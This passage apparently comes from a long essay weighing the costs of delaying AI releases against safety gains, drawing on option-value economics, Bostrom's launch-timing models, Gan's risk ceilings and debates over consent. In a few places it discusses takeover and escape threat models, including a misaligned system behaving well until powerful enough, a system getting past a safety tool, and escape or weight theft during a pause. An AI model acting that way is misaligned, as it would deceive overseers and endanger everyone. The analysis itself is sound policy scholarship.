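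0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8

Now suppose researchers will have a perfect test after one period. If the regulator waits and approves only a system that passes, it loses the first period's benefit but never suffers the catastrophe. Waiting is worth

0.9 × 10 = 9

Approving now passes an ordinary cost–benefit test, because its value of 8 is above zero, but waiting is slightly better. The calculation includes the invisible graveyard as the average of 9 units of benefit that waiting gives up in the first period. Waiting is still better because it avoids an average loss of 10.

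Without the test, approving in the second period would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so the regulator would never approve the system and waiting would be worth nothing. The quasi-option value here is therefore 9. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes this from the option value that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed for business investment, which measures the net advantage of waiting. Approving now was worth 8, so the gain from delay is 9 − 8 = 1, not 9.

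No real test is perfect. If the test catches a dangerous system with probability *q* and never rejects a safe one, approving after a clean result is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × (1 − *q*) × 100 = 10*q* − 1

This beats the 8 from approving now only if *q* is above 0.9, so a test that catches four dangerous systems in five would be useful but would not justify waiting.

If the loss is 1,000 instead of 100, approving now is worth −82, and nobody who accepts the numbers would do it. Approving after a clean test is worth 100*q* − 91, which is positive only if *q* is above 0.91. The required detection rate has hardly changed, but the regulator is now choosing between approving after the test and never approving, rather than between waiting and approving now.

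| Loss if the system is dangerous | Value of approving now | Detection rate that makes waiting for the test the best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13 | No test is good enough |
| 100 | 8 | Above 90% |
| 180 | 0 | Above 50% |
| 1,000 | −82 | Above 91% |
| 100,000 | −9,982 | Above 99.91% |

For small losses, the critics of delay are right, and even a perfect test isn't worth waiting for. For moderate losses, a mediocre test is enough to justify waiting. For very large losses, a regulator should keep withholding the system unless it can find a good enough test.

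It would be hard to establish how reliably a test catches dangerous AI systems. To be 95 per cent confident that it catches at least 91 per cent of them, researchers would have to try it on about 32 dangerous systems without a miss. To be equally confident that it catches at least 99.9 per cent, they would need about 3,000. Researchers can train models to misbehave on purpose and see whether a test catches them, but these models may be easier to catch than ones that became dangerous by accident.

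The results also depend on how likely the system is to be safe. If that probability is 0.99 and the loss is 100, approving now is worth 18.8 and waiting for a perfect test only 9.9. The loss has to reach about 1,000 before waiting is worth as much. False alarms also reduce the value of waiting. In the original example, a test that caught every dangerous system but rejected more than one in nine safe systems would not be worth waiting for. So someone who thinks the danger is remote, or that officials will reject many safe systems, can accept Arrow and Fisher's reasoning and still favour early approval.

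### Limits of the result

Arrow and Fisher's result is less general than it may seem. When people choose how much of a risky product to use, and not just whether to allow it, the prospect of learning more can lead them to use more of it now.

In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein gave a condition that guarantees the irreversibility effect, in which people hold back. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher argue in *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking* that his condition covers more cases than economists had realised. But the effect fails when people are very unwilling to accept less now in return for more later, according to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a version of the same article published by the think tank Resources for the Future.

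Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied how society should manage a risk when it expects information about the damage to arrive over time. Expecting to learn more gives people a reason to limit their exposure now, so that they can still act on what they learn. But they can also expect to make better choices later, which makes the future look less risky, so they can accept more risk today. In the most common kind of model, the first effect is stronger only if people are less cautious than someone who would be indifferent between keeping their wealth and taking an even chance of doubling or halving it. More cautious people would, perhaps surprisingly, use more of the product now than if they expected no new information. Gollier and Treich returned to the question in a 2003 survey of the economics of the precautionary principle.

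This is a good reason not to assume that scientific uncertainty always calls for more restriction. It is a weaker argument against waiting to test a system that nobody could recall. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* also finds that the effect holds whenever information is worth more to people who have kept more flexibility. That condition is easy to meet here, because information about the danger is worth nothing after an irreversible release.

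Robert Pindyck made a more serious objection for approval decisions, which is that restrictions can have irreversible costs too. Sunstein noted the same about climate policy. In work on environmental policy from 2000 onwards, Pindyck treated such costs as a reason to delay a restriction, just as irreversible pollution is a reason to hurry it. The OECD makes the same point about equipment that has only one use.

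Deaths that occur while a regulator waits are also permanent losses, and a delay can do other lasting damage, such as letting a careless rival take the lead. In the example, with a loss of 100 and a perfect test, waiting is better than approving now by only 1 unit, so any further permanent harm from waiting above 1 would make it better to approve now. With a loss of 1,000, waiting is better by 91 units, so the further harm would have to exceed 91 to justify approving now.

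### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

The example assumes that the test becomes available simply because time passes. Some knowledge does come that way, as when outside researchers find better ways to examine a product, but other knowledge comes only from use. The economists Anthony Fisher and Michael Hanemann noted in 1987 that the case for holding back can weaken or reverse if some development is necessary to learn anything.

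Suppose the regulator can withdraw a dangerous system after the first period, when it has done only 10 units of harm. Approving now is then worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 10 = 17, compared with 9 from waiting. Using the system reveals the danger as well as the test would, and people benefit from it in the meantime. Critics of the FDA have this situation in mind, and they may be right about most medicines.

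Even when the possible loss is 1,000, a small release can be worth nearly as much as waiting for a perfect test, but only if the danger shows up at a small scale and stays small. Suppose the regulator allows release to 1 per cent of users in the first period. If the harm shrinks in proportion, the plan is worth 0.9 × (0.1 + 10) − 0.1 × 10 = 8.09. If the system could escape from the 1 per cent and cause the whole loss, the plan is worth about −91, which is worse than releasing it to everyone at once.

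In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, the investor Tewari (2026) finds that a company unsure about installing AI should run a pilot when what it learns is worth more than the pilot costs. The company can abandon the pilot and lose only what it spent on it.

Economists have reached opposite conclusions about how fast society should adopt AI, largely because they make different assumptions about learning. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman modelled learning by waiting in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a new technology makes the economy grow faster but might lead to a disaster, after which some of the industries that adopted it may be unable to go back to the old one. Nobody knows whether the disaster will come, but people grow more confident that it won't as time passes without one. For example, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the technology is dangerous,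 and that a dangerous one has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is dangerous falls to about 1.2 per cent.

"Regulating Transformative Technologies", by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, finds that society should adopt a risky new technology slowly at first and then faster. Companies that don't bear all of the damage adopt it too quickly, and rules that treat every industry alike help but usually don't fully correct this. If the damage would be large and proportional to the technology's productivity gains, society should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly. This is a problem for Chilson's argument about the harm of delaying AI, because the same power that makes delay more harmful also makes a disaster larger. But the result depends on damage rising with productivity, and a technology with great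 benefits and limited dangers would be worth adopting quickly.

The model's main weakness is its assumption that people learn about the technology at the same rate however much anyone uses it. A dangerous medicine that stays in a warehouse for ten years harms nobody, so its safety record provides no evidence about its risks.

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, changed that assumption in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025). In his version, regulators learn about harms by watching what happens when people use AI. This generally favours faster adoption, because harms come to light and regulators can respond sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger if regulators can reverse it.

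Gans's conclusion applies to harms that affect some people first and that a regulator can then stop, such as biased hiring software or bad medical advice. It doesn't apply to a disaster that leaves no regulator to respond, unless milder problems give warning first. Acemoglu and Lensman's conclusion has a different limitation, since a pause is useful only if research continues during it.

### A speed limit

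Regulators will usually learn in both ways at once. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two in one model. A company decides at each date how far to scale up a technology that may be good or bad for society, and a larger scale increases the benefit or the harm. The company can never scale back. It learns about the danger as the scale grows and as time passes, and the two can interact, as when a side effect appears only after people have used a product for long enough.

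The company always knows at least as much as the regulator, but it has the wrong incentives because it bears less of the harm than society does or captures more of the gain. In the example with a loss of 100, a company that would bear only 10 of it values immediate release at 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 10 = 17 and waiting at 9, so it would release the system even though waiting is better for everyone else.

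The regulator could respond with taxes, fixed caps or more complicated rules. It doesn't know exactly what the company knows or wants, so Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule that does best in the worst case. They propose an adaptive speed limit on scaling up the technology. The cap at each date is the speed the regulator would choose if it were in charge and had only its own information, and it revises the cap as it learns more. The company pays nothing below the cap and may not go above it.

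They prove two theorems about this rule, one of which is that no other rule gives a better guarantee against the worst case. In the worst case, the company knows nothing more than the regulator, and the regulator can't do better than its own preferred path. Otherwise, the company might go slower than the cap because it has learned something worrying. Since the company is more willing than society to take risks, going slower is good for society whenever it is good for the company.

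According to the other theorem, if the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the speed limit is the only rule that provides this guarantee and that the regulator would never have a good reason to abandon later. Under other rules, a company might stall or rush to influence what the regulator does next. The regulator might also lose its reason to follow through once the technology had spread.

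In this model, an approval requirement is a speed limit of zero that rises when the evidence is good enough. The model doesn't show that the limit should start at zero. If research alone would teach the regulator little and a small trial would be fairly safe, the best limit would start higher. Koh and Sanguanmoo also let the technology become safer with time, for example because safety researchers solve a problem or legislators pass better laws. A speed limit is still the best rule in that case, and waiting is more valuable because the danger can fall while the regulator learns about it.

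Several assumptions matter for the dispute over AI:

- The company is never more cautious than society. If fear of lawsuits or bad publicity makes it too slow, a cap can't speed it up.
- There is only one company. A rival in a country without the cap could go ahead, and the model has nothing to say about that.
- The regulator can measure the scale of the technology and enforce the cap, which is easier for a data centre than for a model whose weights are already public.
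- Harm is finite, and the regulator can put a number on both the harm and its probability.
- The regulator wants what society wants.

Critics of the FDA reject that last assumption. If officials are as overcautious as these critics think, they would set the cap too low, and the proof that they would have no reason to change it would do little to help patients waiting for a cure.

Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say where the cap should be. They think the 2023 open letter's call for AI companies to pause large experiments "seems premature" in hindsight, because scaling since then has taught people a lot without causing significant harm. That judgement is reasonable on the record so far, but a run of safe releases is only limited evidence that the next one will be safe.

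### Whether small accidents teach

Learning from accidents is the hardest way to learn by doing, but engineers have sometimes done it well. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives two examples. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, NASA's engineers found out exactly what had gone wrong, and six of the seven craft it later sent to land on the moon did so. American investigators study every air crash so closely that fatal accidents now happen less than once in 20 million flight hours. The page contrasts these cases with AI systems that behave in ways nobody predicted. NASA's engineers could learn from the fire because they understood the rocket, but AI developers often can't explain why a model did what it did.

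Some philosophers have made a stranger argument, that preventing small accidents could be a mistake. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but wouldn't stop her falling. Giving it to her would be wrong, because a fall from four feet breaks a few bones and a fall from higher up could kill her. In the same way, if AI is certain to fail at some point, and failures get worse as systems become more powerful, a safety measure that postpones the first failure also makes it worse. They present this as a puzzle that is hard to escape, and ask readers which premise to give up.

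Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that early failure is better simply because it is smaller, not because it teaches, as people sometimes assume. Learning appears in the paper as an objection, since someone might support safety measures because a later and more serious failure would teach people more. They reply that the same reasoning applies to every later climb, and that fallible people would have to apply the lessons almost perfectly. Even an early failure would be large, because they define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.

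The argument rests mostly on the premise that failure is certain. Suppose the first failure would kill 10,000 people without a safety measure and a million with it. If failure is certain either way, the measure does harm. If the measure cuts the chance of any failure to below 1 per cent, it saves lives on average. Unlike chalk, an approval authority can also keep the climber on the ground. But an authority whose tests catch only minor faults could work like chalk, by letting developers and the public trust each more powerful system until one fails badly.

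A related argument by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, which they call accident leveraging, depends more on learning. They think humanity might survive by banning research into more powerful AI, and that an accident is one of the likelier ways to persuade people to ban it. In one of their scenarios, a safety tool stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because no disaster occurs, the research continues, and a later system that can get past the tool destroys humanity. They suggest that people who take this seriously may have reason to prefer liability after an accident to licensing before release, since licensing would prevent more of the accidents.

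Critics of drug regulation want early release because they expect it to save lives. People who fear extinction and support accident leveraging might also accept early release, but for nearly the opposite reason, that something would go wrong while people could still react.

In *Automation and Its Discontents*, a reply in the same journal, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that might never come or might turn out to be unnecessary. They also doubt that the accidents would have the intended effect. After a small one, the people who profit from AI could call it a fixable glitch, and after a very large one it could be too late. There may also be no warning, because a system with the wrong aims might behave well until it was powerful enough to succeed. They think anger over jobs lost to AI is more likely to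 produce a ban.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they want people to be ready to act when an accident happens, and never proposed causing one. They also deny that their proposal amounts to allowing accidents, even if it makes them more likely, because allowing an accident in the morally relevant sense usually means failing to prevent it when one knew one could and was expected to help.

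That defence may work for campaigners who choose to spend their time preparing a response, but it works badly for a regulator, whose job is to prevent accidents. If accident leveraging means only making good use of accidents that happen anyway, it gives a regulator no reason to drop an approval requirement.

They also mention a general problem with learning by doing. The more widely companies and governments use AI, the harder it becomes to get rid of it. A society could learn from an accident that a system was dangerous, but find that its hospitals, banks and power grid no longer worked without it. People would resist withdrawing the system even if the system itself did nothing to prevent it.

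Dangers that build up slowly are even harder to learn from. Kate Vredenburgh discusses these in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025). If each release adds only a little risk, every year without a catastrophe will seem to confirm that the regulator was right to approve the releases.

An approval authority could give the public some of the warnings that accidents give, without the deaths, by publishing the results when a system fails a test. Failed tests may persuade people less than accidents do, and they warn only of dangers that a test can reveal.

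## How much safety a year of delay must buy

A regulator that holds an AI system back for a year gives researchers time to make it safer, but people whom the system might have saved die during that year. Whether the delay is worth it depends on how much safer the system becomes. A small improvement is enough if the initial risk is large, but if the risk is already tiny, no achievable improvement would justify the delay.

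### The largest possible graveyard

At 170,000 deaths a day, roughly 62 million people die each year, or 0.75 per cent of the 8.2 billion people alive. If an AI system ended all deaths on the day of its release, 62 million is the most lives that could be lost by delaying it a year, leaving aside any catastrophe it would have prevented. Extinction would kill everyone, so if every life counts equally, the delay saves more lives than it loses when it cuts the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points, for example from 5 per cent to 4.2 per cent. The required cut is slightly smaller when the risk is high, because some of the people who die during the wait would have died anyway in a release that caused extinction. Starting from a 20 per cent risk, it is about 0.6 points.

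No system will end all deaths on its first day, because new medicines have to go through trials, manufacturing and delivery. For these reasons, Bostrom doubts that systems just short of superintelligence would lower death rates quickly. But a slow rollout doesn't by itself reduce the number of deaths a delay causes. Suppose cures take ten years after release to reach everybody. If the release comes a year late, deaths fall along the same curve a year late, and the extra deaths still add up to 62 million, though they happen further in the future.

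The rollout reduces the deaths caused by delay only if people can do some of the work while they wait. Hospitals could set up trial networks and companies could build factories before the system arrives, so that its cures reach patients sooner afterward. AI systems already on the market also reduce the deaths caused by delay, because patients miss only the benefits the new system would have added. If existing models would eventually produce half of the fall in deaths by themselves, delaying the new one by a year would cause at most 31 million additional deaths.

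The safety gain needed to justify a delay also depends on how long the people the system saves would live. If the system cured diseases but did nothing about ageing, it might give each person who would have died another ten years. A year's delay would then lose 620 million years of life, while extinction would lose about 330 billion, or 40 years for each person.

| What the delayed system would have done | Loss from a year's delay | Cut in extinction risk that makes up for it |
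|---|---|---|
| End all deaths at once | 62 million lives | 0.75 points |
| Give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old | 56 million lives | 0.68 points |
| Bring about half of the fall in deaths, with existing AI doing the rest | 31 million lives | 0.38 points |
| Postpone each death by ten years | 620 million years of life | 0.19 points |

Whether a year of safety work can reduce the risk by that much depends on how large the risk is to begin with. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, it takes 2 percentage points off a risk of 20 per cent but only 0.1 points off a risk of 1 per cent. With the same estimate of deaths caused by delay, a regulator could reasonably hold back a system in the first case and release it in the second.

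### When to stop waiting

Comparing one year with the next leads to a general rule for when to launch. Let p be the risk that a launch causes extinction, and suppose safety progress reduces it at a steady proportional rate k. Let m be the background hazard, the yearly chance of the loss that goes on while the system is withheld. After t years, the share of what there was to save that still remains is e^(−mt), and a launch succeeds with probability 1 − p. The best time to launch is when the product of the two is largest:

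e^(−mt) × (1 − p(t))

Waiting a little longer lowers the launch risk at the rate kp. It also loses a fraction m of the people or the future that a successful launch would have benefited, which matters only if the launch would have succeeded, so the loss is m(1 − p). Waiting pays as long as kp is the larger of the two. They are equal, and the time has come to launch, when

p = m / (m + k)

Suppose the risk from the technology starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, which makes k about 0.105. If the background hazard is 2.5 per cent a year, the rule is to launch when the risk reaches 19 per cent, after less than five months. If the background hazard is 0.1 per cent a year, with everything else unchanged, the rule is to launch when the risk reaches 0.9 per cent, after 29 years.

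According to Bostrom, who cites it as a forerunner of his own, Binder published a minimal model of this trade-off in 2021. It weighs the extinction risk that builds up while humanity waits against the one-off risk of creating a superintelligence. The best time to launch is when the proportional rate at which waiting improves the chance of a safe launch equals the background rate of extinction risk.

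Slower safety progress can justify launching at a higher risk. If research removes only 1 per cent of the risk each year and the hazard is 0.1 per cent, the rule permits a launch at 9 per cent, because another year of waiting would reduce the risk so little. With no progress at all, it permits a launch at any risk short of certainty. That result depends on the hazard continuing for ever, so that anyone who waits long enough is sure to lose everything. This is a fair assumption about individual deaths if nobody finds a way to stop ageing, but a poor one about extinction. If the total chance of extinction from every other cause, over the whole future, were 10 per cent, never launching would leave a 90 per cent chance of survival, and any launch with a risk above 10 per cent would lower it.

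### Which hazard counts

The two hazards in the example reflect different views about who matters. On the impersonal view, waiting puts the whole future of humanity at risk, so m is the yearly chance of extinction from causes other than AI. The 0.1 per cent is only illustrative, and would come to about 10 per cent over a century, roughly the total of Toby Ord's guesses in *The Precipice* with AI left out. Only the part of this risk that advanced AI would remove should count against delay. On the person-affecting view, m is the death rate of people now alive.

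Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argues that each year's delay in developing very advanced technology loses an enormous number of lives worth living, because a huge population could otherwise have spread through the accessible universe. It still concludes that someone who wants the most total happiness should put safety first. If a good future could last a billion years, a year's delay loses a billionth of it, while raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point gains a hundredth. On those figures, the extra percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. Bostrom thought that people who hold a person-affecting form of utilitarianism should accept a modified version of the same conclusion.

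In his 2026 paper on timing, Bostrom takes up the person-affecting view. He assumes that the average person has about 40 years left, which he converts to a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5 per cent, a year. A successful launch would cut that rate to about 1 in 1,400, the rate for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait in his model is about eight months. This is slightly longer than under the simple rule because he also counts the years people live before the launch. If the starting risk is below about 19 per cent, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately.

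The death rate of 2.5 per cent is hard to reconcile with the 170,000 deaths a day that he cites in the same paper. It would mean about 205 million deaths next year, more than three times the real number. The figures differ because he treats people as equally likely to die at any age, when most deaths come in old age and half the world's people are in their early thirties or younger. In his model, 22 per cent of the people now alive die within ten years, compared with about 8 per cent at the actual rate.

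The table applies the simple rule to all three hazards, starting each time from a risk of 20 per cent.

| Background hazard | Safety progress of 10% a year | Safety progress of 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (Bostrom's death rate) | Launch at 19%, after 5 months | Launch at 3.5%, after 2.5 years |
| 0.75% (actual death rate) | Launch at 6.6%, after 10 years | Launch at 1.1%, after 4 years |
| 0.1% (illustrative extinction risk) | Launch at 0.9%, after 29 years | Launch at 0.14%, after 7 years |

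The ten years in the middle row is a slight overestimate, since people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. Nine years is probably closer. Even so, much of the haste Bostrom derives from the person-affecting view comes from a simplification about death rates. He warns readers not to fixate on his numbers, but changing this one turns an almost immediate launch into a delay of most of a decade. Correcting the simplification doesn't reconcile the two views. After 29 years, around a quarter of the people alive today would be dead, and someone who cared only about them would think the wait far too long.

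Bostrom recognises that a lower death rate would justify more patience. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years without superintelligence, he thinks it might make sense to launch in 50 years instead, since most people could expect to live to see it. Weaker AI systems that find good medicines would therefore reduce the case for rushing the stronger ones, even on the person-affecting view. He doesn't estimate how likely such a slowdown is, as one of his readers complained. He also considers that nearly superintelligent systems could make the world more dangerous by spreading the means to build biological weapons or by provoking wars. A higher death rate during the wait would shorten the best delay.

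### Old and young

People of different ages have conflicting interests in the launch date, which an average leaves out. An 80-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 5 per cent chance of dying in the next year. Under the timing rule, with safety progress of 10 per cent a year, she should accept any launch risk up to about 32 per cent. A healthy 20-year-old, whose yearly chance of dying is below 0.1 per cent, would do better to wait around 20 years, until his death rate starts to climb. Bostrom adds that sick, poor or miserable people also have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. If a society gives extra weight to the worst off, its best launch date moves earlier.

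He considers the opposing argument that a person who has lived about 70 years has had a full life and loses little by dying, so the young have the stronger claim and the launch should wait. He rejects this, partly because old people don't seem to agree. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. That is decent evidence that old people want to go on living, but not that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to do so. He thinks such concerns for family roughly cancel out, since the young care about their parents too. But a failed launch would kill the grandchildren as well, while a delay would let the grandparents die at about the age they expected to.

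### Now or never: the 97 per cent figure

The best-known number in Bostrom's paper comes from its simplest model, in which the only choice is to launch now or never. Without superintelligence, people can expect 40 more years. With it, they can expect 1,400, provided it doesn't kill them. If x is the chance that it does, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If a successful launch gave people only 20 extra years, the cut-off would be 33 per cent.

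The inequality shows only that, up to a 97 per cent chance of extinction, an existing person's average remaining lifespan is longer with a launch than with a permanent ban. It does not show that such a risk is acceptable, though the heading of his table, "Acceptable AI-risk", could suggest otherwise. An approval agency does not face a choice between launching now and never launching, because it can also approve a launch later. With that option, the threshold in his own model drops from 97 per cent to about 19 per cent if safety improves by 10 per cent a year, and to about 3 per cent if it improves by 50 per cent a year.

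The average can also come from a gamble that few people would take. A 90 per cent chance of dying at once and a 10 per cent chance of living 1,400 years averages 140 years, far more than 40. Bostrom notes that few people would bet their lives on a coin toss even to double the years they have left, and in later versions of the model he gives each extra year of life less value than the one before. This lengthens the best delays, though seldom by more than a few years.

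Even after that correction, the model counts a 20 per cent chance that everybody dies the same as the certain death of 20 per cent of people. Bostrom explains in a footnote that the risk can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Readers pointed out that most people would regard the certain deaths as mass murder, and that the 20 per cent chance is in one way worse, since it might leave nobody to carry on. Bostrom answered that there may be reasons to treat a lottery that kills people differently from letting a technology develop, even if the numbers match. That reply relies on moral rules that a count of life-years leaves out, and anyone who accepts it should expect such rules to matter to the launch decision too.

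### Growth is a weaker reason than longer lives

Chilson's case against an approval requirement was partly about economic progress, as well as medicine. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones examined how long a society should keep running AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer.

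Suppose AI makes people 10 per cent richer every year but carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, and people value a year of life at six times their yearly spending. Running the AI for another year brings a gain worth 10 per cent of their spending and an expected loss worth 6 per cent, so it is worth doing. But as people get richer, extra spending matters less to them, and a year of life becomes worth more relative to what they spend. They should stop once a year of life is worth ten times their yearly spending.

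If each doubling of income always adds the same amount to well-being, that point arrives after 40 years, when people are 55 times richer and the accumulated risk of extinction is 33 per cent. If the value of an extra dollar falls with the square of income instead, the point arrives after about four and a half years, when people are 57 per cent richer and the accumulated risk is 4 per cent. Economists disagree about which assumption is more accurate, and many of their estimates are closer to the second.

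In Jones's model, a society should tolerate far more risk if AI lowers death rates as well as raising incomes, because additional years of healthy life lose value more slowly than additional dollars. The invisible-graveyard argument is therefore strongest when it is about deaths. It justifies much less risk of extinction when it is about lost prosperity, unless the value of extra wealth falls far more slowly than most economists assume.

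### Pausing once the system exists

Safety research probably won't progress at a steady rate. Until someone builds a superintelligence, researchers can study only weaker systems. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once it exists, because they can then examine it directly, run it under restrictions and use it to help with the research. Progress then slows as the easy problems run out. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70 per cent for the first few months after the system is ready, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 per cent for the following five years and 2 per cent after that.

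If the risk is 20 per cent when the system is ready, the best pause in this scenario is 1.3 years, the length of the two fast periods. That cuts the risk to about 10 per cent. If the risk starts at 5 per cent, the best pause is under four months. The model also lets people choose how fast to reach this stage, and the paper summarises the best strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When the system would otherwise be ten years away and would carry a 20 per cent risk, the model favours building it immediately and then pausing for the same 1.3 years.

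These results rely on his person-affecting assumptions. With the same schedule of progress and a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, the timing rule gives a pause of about 33 years and a risk at launch of nearly 5 per cent. The risk stays that high because research is so slow by then that waiting longer would reduce it very little. Someone who takes the impersonal view might reasonably refuse to launch at 5 per cent and look for a different design, an option that this schedule of steadily shrinking progress doesn't include.

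Bostrom also adds safety tests. The system's initial risk is unknown, and equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent. Each time research has cut the risk by another fifth, the developer runs a test, which a riskier system is more likely to fail. The best policy is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and to hold it back if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 per cent. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but raises the risk from 15 to 17 per cent, because systems that pass can launch without a long precautionary delay.

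A properly run approval process would resemble this policy more than a moratorium of fixed length. In all eight of his scenarios, the testing policy does better than the best fixed pause, though usually only slightly. He points out that testing helps only if the results can change the decision, so it is useless to an official who would refuse every system or a company that would release every one.

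His model assumes that a finished but unreleased system is harmless while researchers study it, which weakens the case for pausing late. If the system could escape, or thieves could steal its weights, each month of the pause would add risk, and the danger would be greatest when he expects safety research to be most productive.

### How productive is safety research?

Nearly all of these answers depend on how much risk a year of research removes, and nobody has measured that. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks what a regulator can promise without knowing it. In the model, an AI company divides its computing power among serving customers, developing stronger systems and researching safety. Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later system less dangerous. Danger comes both from continuing to run a system and from each move to a stronger one, and a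 pause stops only the second kind.

The scenario covers the 18 months in which AI might go from fully automating programming to outperforming the best human experts at nearly everything. At full speed, the chance that humans permanently lose control is 75 per cent. If outside assessors cap each company's risk, it falls to 40 per cent. Spending a year on safety research before following the original development path leaves a risk of 8 per cent, even if safety research is only about 70 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes. With that delay, customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have got from AI services over five years, and all of it over the first two.

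The figures rest on judgement. The 75 and the 40 per cent come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan states that the scenario's numbers "are not estimates". To get the productivity of safety research, Gan assumes that the 40 per cent outcome is equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start, then works backwards to find that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 per cent of all later danger. If the AI Futures Project is wrong about how much its preferred policy would help, the 8.3 per cent is wrong too.

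Taken at face value, the fall in risk from 75 to 40 per cent is more than 40 times the 0.75 percentage points needed to make up for a year of deaths. The fall is so large mostly because the risk at full speed is so high, and Gan notes that others put that risk much lower. Forecasters at Samotsvety gave a 25 per cent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and the median answers in surveys of AI researchers were 5 to 10 per cent.

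A pause can still be worthwhile at these lower figures if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes. A year's pause at the start then removes about 63 per cent of the risk, whatever its size, so it saves more lives than it loses if the risk at full speed is above about 1.2 per cent. If safety research is only a tenth as productive, the risk has to be above about 10 per cent. At a risk of 5 per cent, the pause is therefore worthwhile under the first assumption but not the second. These thresholds apply if losing control would kill everyone. If it would kill only half of humanity, they roughly double on a simple count of lives.

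Research productivity also limits what a regulator can guarantee. Gan considers a regulator that promises to cap the monthly risk at about 1.6 per cent for each of three companies and to delay development by no more than a year, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as in the scenario, no rule can keep both promises. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit avoids this problem because the regulator revises it while learning, but then nobody can say in advance how long the delay will last. A law that sets both a strict safety standard and a firm deadline therefore depends on safety research being productive enough to meet them.

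Gan and Bostrom also disagree about when to pause. In Gan's main scenario, an extra month of safety research is worth most at the beginning, because what researchers learn protects everything that comes later. From just before month 16 of the 18, an extra month at the usual level of safety research does more harm than good, because the system in use is already dangerous and little remains to protect. But if stronger systems triple the productivity of safety research, and half of what researchers learn early on stops being useful by the end, the best time for a year's pause moves to the tenth month. A pause then leaves a risk of 27 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for one at the start. So the case for waiting until the system exists depends on early research going out of date, which researchers could partly check by testing whether safety methods developed on older models still work on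 newer ones.

### Consent and people not yet born

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the drive to accelerate AI abhorrent and worries that politicians will take Bostrom's paper literally. He also objects that the paper doesn't mention consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds a superintelligence, though not everybody, since requiring unanimity would amount to a ban. And he doubts that the paper's model captures what people want. He thinks most people, if asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept in return for living to 1,000, would find the question crazy rather than answer 95 per cent, 20 per cent or even 1 per cent.

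Bostrom hasn't answered Häggström point by point, but he has replied to readers who raised similar complaints. He says a patient makes the final decision about surgery but can still use an analysis of the risks. Similarly, someone can work out how a launch would affect people's interests without settling who ought to decide. This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't fix the surgery analogy, since most people might never have agreed to the launch.

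Under a rule requiring majority consent, if most people are healthy and under 50, they may keep voting to wait while the old and the sick die. Those who lose that vote also suffer something they didn't agree to. Defending Häggström's rule requires arguing that leaving people to an illness they already have is different from exposing them to a new danger, a distinction that a count of lives leaves out.

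His other main objection is that Bostrom ignores future generations. Bostrom replies that he left the impersonal view for later work and wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, only that it is one part of a more complicated position and worth studying separately. That is a normal way to do philosophy, and the second sentence of his abstract names the person-affecting stance. But the first sentence, which readers are most likely to repeat, says without qualification that developing superintelligence "is not like playing Russian roulette". On the impersonal view, the roulette comparison is much more apt than Bostrom allows, since the loss would include everyone who might have lived afterwards. One reader added that any earlier generation could have used the same reasoning to risk humanity's survival for a slim hope of immortality.

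It isn't clear that ordinary people share the impersonal view either. In a 2019 study by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, most participants did not treat extinction as uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that killed 80 per cent of people. More did when asked to think about the long-term consequences. Bostrom notes that governments spend far more on the present population than on distant generations, and often leave the latter with large debts.

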